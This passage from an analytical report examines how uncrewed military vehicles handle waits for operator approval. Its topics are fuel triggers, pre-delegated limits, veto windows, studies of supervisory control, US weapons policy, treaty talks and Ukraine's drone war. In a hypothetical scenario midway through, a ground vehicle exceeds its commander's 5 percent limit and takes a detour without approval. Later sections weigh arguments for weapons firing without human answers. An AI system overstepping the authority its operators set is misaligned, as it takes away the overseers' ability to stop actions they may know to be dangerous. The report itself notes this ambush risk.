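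The same paper addresses a UUV that could report immediately, but only by using battery power it needs later. Its method finds which messages must be prompt. It first assumes that the vehicles send no messages. If the plan fails, the method identifies the time limits that conflict, shortens one of the delays involved, and tests the plan again. Two versions of the search are fast but may call for more communication than necessary, while a slower one finds the solution that needs the least. Shortening a delay never breaks a plan that already works.

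### Replace the clock with fuel, position and threat

A vehicle's condition can also trigger its fallback. The UAV near the radar could hold until it is down to the 52 minutes of fuel it needs to continue the mission, rather than for a fixed 8 minutes. If it starts the hold with 57 minutes of fuel instead of 60, this rule ends the hold after 5 minutes, while the fixed hold would leave it 3 minutes short of fuel.

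Position and threats can also serve as triggers. If a UUV can find a suspicious object again from 150 metres away, it should return to the object or get a position fix before its estimated error reaches 150 metres. At a drift of 100 metres an hour, the error takes an hour and a half to grow that large, but in a strong current it may take much less. Position is a less reliable trigger than fuel because the UUV has to estimate this error. A UAV could leave as soon as it detects a radar starting to track it, even if it has waited only a minute.

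The vehicle still needs a time limit alongside these triggers, because a target can leave while the tanks are full and a long silence suggests a broken link. It should act on whichever limit it reaches first. A faulty sensor could end a mission unnecessarily, so the software might require several matching readings if there is time to take them. Air traffic controllers may find a turn that depends on fuel harder to predict than one after a fixed number of minutes.

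### Recalculate the fallback during the wait

The fuel needed for the next step can change while a vehicle waits. With a 25-minute flight home, the UAV near the radar can leave as late as minute 25 and still land with its reserve. If a stronger wind lengthens the flight to 33 minutes, the UAV has to leave by minute 17. A UAV that recalculates this limit every minute can leave in time or look for a closer place to land.

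In the 2017 Reaper crash, the aircraft followed an old plan that was too long for its remaining fuel. Even a simple check of fuel against the stored route could have exposed the problem, and could have triggered a switch to a shorter plan if one was stored.

The calculation should also account for aging information. *A Knowledge-Centric Communication For Autonomous Cislunar Networks* (2026), on communication between Earth and the Moon, warns against a system that stays equally confident in its last observation throughout a silence. It recommends tracking how uncertainty grows so that the system can keep making cautious decisions. For the UAV, this means treating a mobile launcher as a threat to a growing area and choosing a route home that avoids that area.

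A simulation of UAV teams gives some evidence for choosing a fallback based on current information. *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (Chong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated UAVs following a target until a building disrupted the tracking UAV's connection. In one version, the team used backups assigned before the mission. In another, the software chose a response based on current conditions, such as each UAV's position, energy and connection. It could send the data by another path, add a relay, move a UAV or give the task to another UAV.

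Over 50 runs, the preassigned backups succeeded 82 percent of the time, with a median recovery time of 8.17 seconds. Choosing backups during the mission succeeded every time, with a median of 4.89 seconds. A central controller that replanned for the whole team also succeeded every time, but took 9.10 seconds. In simpler missions, the methods performed about equally well. The simulation involved UAVs replacing each other, not waiting for a person, so it supports the general idea more than any particular design for waiting.

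Chong and colleagues limit the risk of untested plans by having the software build missions from steps and branches that have already passed safety checks, and by having separate controllers enforce fixed safety rules. A UAV could similarly choose among several approved routes home instead of generating a new one.

Onboard planning for UUVs dates back to at least 2008, when McGann, Py and colleagues described a system that combines planning with estimates of the vehicle's uncertain state in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. In *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022) used simulations and trials in Loch Ness to test a planner that accounts for uncertainty, and report that it did better than hand-designed rules. The planner's task was to collect data from underwater sensors, which is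 easier to undo than many decisions that require a human.

### Take steps that suit either answer

A waiting vehicle can often do something useful whether the answer is yes or no. A UUV can photograph an object from another side, and a UAV can move towards a point within reach of both the target and home.

Suppose the first 4 minutes of the UAV's detour are outside the radar's range and inside airspace it already has permission to use. The UAV can fly this part instead of circling while it waits. If the operator refuses the detour, the UAV can turn back, so its flight home will take at most 29 minutes.

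| After 4 minutes | Circling | Flying the start of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Fuel needed for the mission, with reserve | 52 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Time left to approve the detour | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Fuel needed to fly home, with reserve | 35 minutes | At most 39 minutes |
| Time left to turn for home | 21 minutes | At least 17 minutes |

This moves the decision deadline from minute 8 to minute 12. The UAV then has less time to fly home, but it had plenty.

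A step is reversible in this sense only if the vehicle can still carry out either answer afterwards, so the software should check the fuel and time limits for both before each step. Some steps only look reversible. For example, a UUV that surfaces to get a faster answer can dive again, but an enemy may already have seen it.

### Give permission in advance, up to a limit

An operator can avoid some waits by approving small changes before the mission. For mine-hunting UUVs, van Diggelen and colleagues propose work agreements that list the permitted actions. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use a numerical limit instead. They propose that a commander state a mission's purpose and limits and let the machine decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant human supervision needs a reliable link, which an enemy can attack.

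A fictional scenario illustrates this. An uncrewed ground vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the route and the main limits back to the commander.

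On the way, the track is dustier than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. It reports this to the commander but does not need approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main aims were to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves it.

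On a 40-minute journey, the 5 percent limit would be 2 minutes and the detour would add 2 minutes and 48 seconds. Waiting 2 minutes for permission would add as much time as the vehicle could have added without asking, so a limit on delay should also count the time spent waiting.

The order in this scenario also has two gaps. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each change separately or to the total added to the journey, which is 9 to 10 percent. The order also doesn't cover what to do if a message fails. The commander could have allowed a detour of up to 10 percent if no reply came within a minute, and specified a safe place to wait if the detour would be longer.

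Hepworth and colleagues treat the commander's later approval as a sign that the vehicle acted well. But if the commander had known about an ambush on the detour, a refusal would have arrived too late. The scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often a real vehicle would interpret its orders correctly. The law may also limit which decisions a commander can delegate in this way.

### Prepare the answer for the operator

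A plan is also more likely to survive if the operator answers sooner. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues report a NASA simulation of software designed to help with this. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four small drones mapping a wildfire. In one type of event, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the other, bad weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

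The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when it changed. Once the score reached 50, it recommended a response, such as returning to base, and selected it on the screen. The pilot could accept it, change it or choose something else. Without the assistant, pilots could choose the same responses but had to notice the problem themselves.

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
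|---|---|---|
| Battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the weather event, pilots took an average of 33.5 seconds to carry out a response with the assistant and 66.8 seconds without it. The 66.8-second average covers only the five pilots who acted, so it leaves out the worst cases, the pilots who did not act. In the battery event, the averages were 43 seconds with the assistant and 77.5 seconds without it, but they come from five pilots and two pilots, respectively.

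Dulchinos and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and report no significant differences in performance or in pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. The clearest benefit was that more pilots acted at all, which fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that lost situation awareness caused the longest waits.

All but one of the pilots followed the assistant's recommendations in both events, and the remaining pilot acted before receiving a recommendation. The recommendations were scripted to suit the problem, so the study does not show whether pilots would have noticed a bad one.

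## May the vehicle act when nobody answers, and what happens when it does?

Management by exception shortens the wait because the vehicle can act without an answer. But the operator's silence is then harder to interpret, because they may agree with the action or may not have seen it.

### One person, four UAVs

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compared management by exception with three arrangements in which a person had to fire every weapon. Cummings and Mitchell later used the wait times from this experiment to estimate how many UAVs one person can supervise.

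The 12 participants had 90 to 120 minutes of training before their two 30-minute sessions. None had controlled an uncrewed aircraft more advanced than a shop-bought model.

In each session, the UAVs had 19 targets to destroy. Every target had a set time on target, with 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it. The original plan brought each UAV to its target only 30 seconds before the arming window opened. New orders disrupted the plan, more often in the harder of the two sessions. Some orders removed a target, and the operator had to make sure no UAV fired on it.

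Mitchell and colleagues call the four levels of automation manual (a table), passive (a timeline), active (a timeline with warnings and suggested delays) and super active (management by exception). Three people used each level. At the super active level, the computer displayed a countdown of up to 30 seconds before it armed or fired a weapon, so that the operator could veto the action.

| Measure | Best level | Worst level |
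|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Super active | Active |
| Interaction waits | Super active and active | Manual and passive |
| Queue waits | Super active and passive | Active and manual |
| Waits from lost awareness | Super active | Active |
| Wrongly destroyed targets | Active and passive | Manual and super active |

Management by exception appears to perform best on most measures, but the evidence is weak. In the harder session, super active operators scored significantly higher than active ones (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than manual or passive ones. In the easier session, the levels didn't differ significantly.

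At least one UAV was waiting for its operator for an average of 346 seconds per session, about a fifth of the time. This total was lowest at the super active level. Operators who lost more time through lack of awareness also scored much lower, with a correlation of −0.89. Part of that correlation arises because Mitchell and colleagues added 30 seconds to the waiting time for each missed target, which also lost the operator points.

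The wrongly destroyed targets are the main argument against management by exception. Eight times, a UAV destroyed a target that commanders had taken off the list, and seven of these errors came in the harder session. The study's summary calls the targets "friendly" and reports that management by exception led to more of these errors. That is true only in comparison with the passive and active levels, since the manual level, where a person fired every weapon, had the most.

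With so few errors, the differences between levels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.878). Mitchell and colleagues suggest that super active operators became complacent and left firing to the computer, while manual operators were so busy following a fixed routine that they fired out of habit. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them. It does show that requiring a person to fire doesn't ensure that they have thought about the target.

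### Why a helpful forecast made things worse

The active display searched up to 15 minutes ahead for moments when several UAVs would need attention at once. It highlighted those moments, dimmed the rest of the timeline and suggested delaying one of the targets. The display shortened interaction waits, but in the harder session, added waits from queues and lost awareness outweighed that benefit.

Rescheduling one target also changed when the UAV reached its later targets, so solving one clash could create another. This helps explain why operators became so absorbed in the schedule.

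They could request a delay as often as they liked, but the chance of approval shrank as the target's time approached. For a request *t* seconds ahead, it was

$$P(\text{approved}) = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

That is 86 percent at 15 minutes and 12 percent at one minute. Operators didn't know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests did better. Mitchell and colleagues observed that many operators kept asking until the last moment, and suggest that these operators overestimated a small chance.

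Repeating the request may have been more reasonable than that suggests. Each answer took 5 seconds, so an operator could make 12 requests in the last minute. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one request succeeded was about 58 percent. But an operator who did this spent up to a minute trying to save one target while the other three UAVs went unsupervised.

The timeline also drew attention away from the map. Many operators at the passive and active levels rarely looked at the map, and some flew UAVs through marked threats. Manual operators had to compare times on two screens, so they kept checking both. The problem may be specific to this display, which did not limit the number of warnings or show how uncertain its forecasts were.

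Overloaded operators reacted in two ways. One kept two UAVs close to their planned routes but left another circling for more than seven minutes, so that it missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four UAVs and did badly with all of them until he gave up on one. When a UAV gets no answer, the operator may therefore have abandoned it to save the rest.

### Can a person veto in time?

Super active operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times. They used the veto box in only five of these cases, and in the other eight they removed the target from the UAV's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and weren't just clicking boxes. However, five cases give little information about how well a last-second veto works.

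A simple calculation shows how much depends on the operator's attention. If the time to notice and judge a proposed action follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* seconds, the chance of missing a 30-second window is

$$P(\text{too late}) = e^{-30/m}$$

An operator who takes 10 seconds on average misses 5 percent of the windows. The share rises to 37 percent at an average of 30 seconds and 61 percent at 60 seconds. Operators miss more windows when boxes appear in bursts. If four boxes appear together and each takes 10 seconds to check, the operator finishes the fourth after 40 seconds, by which time the weapon has already fired.

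Giving the operator more time to object helps only if the UAV can start the countdown early. In the MIT experiment, the countdown ran before a scheduled firing time, so it didn't delay the shot. A UAV that has just found an unexpected target can't start the countdown in advance, so if it gives the operator two minutes to object, it has to wait two minutes even when the operator has no objection.

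Later work shows how a good average score can hide weak supervision. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, report a 2022 study in which each participant worked with four simulated UAVs to find and classify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. The study analysed 41 people, each of whom flew four five-minute missions:

| Level | Who classified the target |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
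| Advice | The person, after a suggestion from the UAV |
| Consent | The UAV, once the person confirmed |
| Veto | The UAV, with the person free to correct it afterwards |

People identified more targets correctly at the consent and veto levels than at the other two, and reported less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. But at levels where the UAVs classified targets or suggested a label, the UAVs got two wrong in each mission. People left these mistakes uncorrected most often at the veto level, where they also found the fewest targets that the UAVs had missed. The UAVs were right about 92 percent of the time, so a person could score well by doing very little.

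The study tested corrections after the fact, which is easier than stopping a weapon before it fires. More than half of the participants had no drone experience. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people who were unusually trusting or distrustful, and who may have been the most likely to accept everything or check everything.

They cite an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002), in which people did best when the automation asked for consent. With more automation, operators could lose track of events and notice problems too late. The MIT result was the opposite, perhaps because firing at a listed target at a set time was a routine task that busy people often forgot. Automation is more likely to help with such a task than with deciding whether the target belongs on the list.

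In air defence, a missed veto can be fatal. Mitchell and colleagues note that crews often ran the US Army's Patriot missile system in a mode similar to the level they call super active. In the Iraq war, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

### Moving the vehicle is different from using force

Few people object when an aircraft turns by itself to avoid a collision, and industry standards allow this as a last resort. Letting an aircraft change route or fly home by itself is also less controversial than letting it attack, because most mistakes waste time or fuel and someone can often correct them.

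| Decision | Harm if the vehicle acts wrongly | Harm if it waits too long | Sensible default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | It leaves the path that controllers expect | It collides | Turn |
| Changing route | It wastes fuel or enters a closed or dangerous area | It misses its time on target | Use a route approved in advance |
| Going home | It abandons the mission | It runs out of energy | Leave while it still has a reserve |
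| Attacking a new target | It may kill the wrong people | The target may escape or attack first | Hold fire |

These defaults have exceptions. An armed UAV that changes route might cross a border, and even an unarmed one can kill someone if it comes down on a street. A UUV that surfaces in a shipping lane can endanger a crew. Whether a vehicle may act without an answer should therefore depend more on the harm the specific action can do than on its general type, such as rerouting or surfacing.

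Guiding a weapon during the last part of its flight is a harder case. A person selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone steers itself into the target even if jamming cuts the link. The person has decided to use force, but without the link can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. An opinion article on the war in Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, lists such guidance among the main uses of autonomy in weapons, along with navigation through jamming and collision avoidance, and describes full autonomy as rare.

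### What the US rules require

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform doesn't select and engage new targets by itself when its link fails or degrades. It may then attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected, so a lost link doesn't automatically stop an attack that a person has ordered.

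Under the directive, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon should also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it should end the attack or get further input from the operator, but without a link it can only end the attack.

The rules are looser for defence. According to The Cipher Brief, the directive permits weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision when an attack, such as many missiles fired at a base or ship, is too fast or too large for a person to approve each engagement. This is management by exception, and the supervisor can still intervene if there is time.

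In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revision.

US targeting doctrine, which sets out how forces choose what to attack, has already moved towards more autonomy. A revision approved in April foresees a shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to another version of the report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

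A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter is about future ones. But the official's assurance doesn't cover how much time the human has to answer or what happens if they don't.

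### No new treaty, but existing duties

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries discussed one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that they reached a compromise, under which a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding.

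Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed immediate negotiations on stricter rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

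Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country can therefore use more autonomy in a war and still favour international limits on it.

The law of armed conflict applies in the meantime. Its main rules on attacks appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

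Under the protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend it.

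None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve every shot, but they make it risky to act on an old approval. Suppose a commander approves an attack on trucks in an empty field, and the UAV loses its link and arrives 20 minutes later. By then, an ambulance may have stopped beside the trucks. The commander can't see it, and the UAV may not recognise it.

The people who launch such a weapon therefore have to consider what might change before it arrives. They could make the approval expire after five minutes, or limit it to a small area or a specific target. In Just Security's example, a swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that has since scattered. If the approval covered only the original formation, the swarm would have to request new approval or return. A narrow approval limits the risk to civilians, but it makes the mission more likely to fail when nobody answers.

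### Approval in name only in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a human can remain responsible for approving targets without having enough time to judge them. The Cipher Brief's article describes Avengers, an AI system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in footage from drones and cameras. It doesn't fire weapons. People check its results and decide how to use scarce ammunition, and Ukrainian officials say it is meant to filter information for human judgement. The article warns that exhausted staff may accept recommendations they can't properly review.

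The number alone doesn't prove that this happens. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each check took 2 minutes, the work would fill 400 hours a week, or ten people working 40 hours each without a break. At 10 minutes per check, it would take 50 people. A large army could find that many, but targets don't arrive evenly, and quiet hours later don't help an analyst who has only ten seconds during an attack.

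Speed is therefore a bigger problem than the weekly total. According to the article, cheap drones and automated identification have cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from days to minutes. If a target will be gone in three minutes and finding the right analyst takes two, the analyst has one minute to check the image, look for civilians and confirm that no friendly unit is nearby. The records may show a human approval even if the analyst had time for only one of these checks.

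Jamming can also weaken approval. A person may have plenty of time to choose a target before the drone enters a jammed area, but can't correct a mistake or respond to a change afterwards. The article mentions jamming only briefly, as a reason to automate navigation, so it is better evidence for the effect of tempo. It is an opinion piece that describes a serious risk but doesn't measure how long Ukrainian analysts spend on each target or how often they reject one, so it can't show how common the problem is.

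Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. This is arguably more honest than asking someone to approve hundreds of interceptions faster than anyone can manage, because the responsibility clearly lies with the people who set the rules and switched the system on.

The war also gives Ukraine a reason to move operators away from the front. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Remote control can solve part of this problem without giving the machine more authority, but only while the communication link works. In late 2025, armed ground robots held positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations.

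### Should a vehicle ever fire without an answer?

The case for acting alone is strongest when a delay would lead to deaths. Suppose 30 attack drones reach a city's defences within two minutes, and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only 12, so 18 get through even if no interceptor misses. The Cipher Brief's article argues that requiring approvals during such an attack can lead to more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

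The article gives no casualty figures to support this, and there are other ways to save time. Three operators could approve all 30 interceptions if they divided the drones among themselves perfectly. One operator could approve the whole wave at once, although that comes close to supervised autonomy. An automatic defence can also hit the wrong aircraft, as the Patriot did, so the argument is more convincing in airspace closed to crewed aircraft than near a working airport.

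Another view is that a human must make any decision to use force, however long it takes. An operator's failure to answer in time gives the vehicle no new information, a killing is irreversible, and someone must be responsible for it. On this view, the vehicle shouldn't attack if a person has no time to judge. When the vehicle is searching for targets, holding fire often means a missed opportunity, but a missile launcher that escapes may be used to kill people the next day.

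Opponents can reply that human control doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the MIT experiment, people who fired every weapon themselves still destroyed targets they should have spared. But each was supervising four UAVs under heavy time pressure, so the same result could justify giving each person fewer vehicles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a position between these two. It argues that humans must keep control over decisions to use force, according to Khaama Press. A News reports that it wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. An interceptor that attacks only drones might be acceptable under those limits, but a UAV that searches for soldiers would not be.

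A third approach is to let authority depend on the decision. Rebensky and colleagues cite advice from Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) to use high automation for collecting and analyzing information, but less for high-risk decisions and actions. The Cipher Brief's article recommends that planners write down the human's role in each type of mission, the reason for it, and its drawbacks for speed, survival and the risk of escalation. It also recommends reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy against fast mass attacks.

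This fits the evidence better than one rule for everything, but some decisions are both urgent and high-stakes. Suppose a UAV sees a crewed launcher that seems about to fire at a ship. If the UAV waits for approval, the ship's crew could die. But the launcher might belong to an ally or be taking part in an exercise, and firing on it would kill the people inside. Sorting decisions by speed would let the UAV fire, while sorting them by the harm of a mistake would make it wait.
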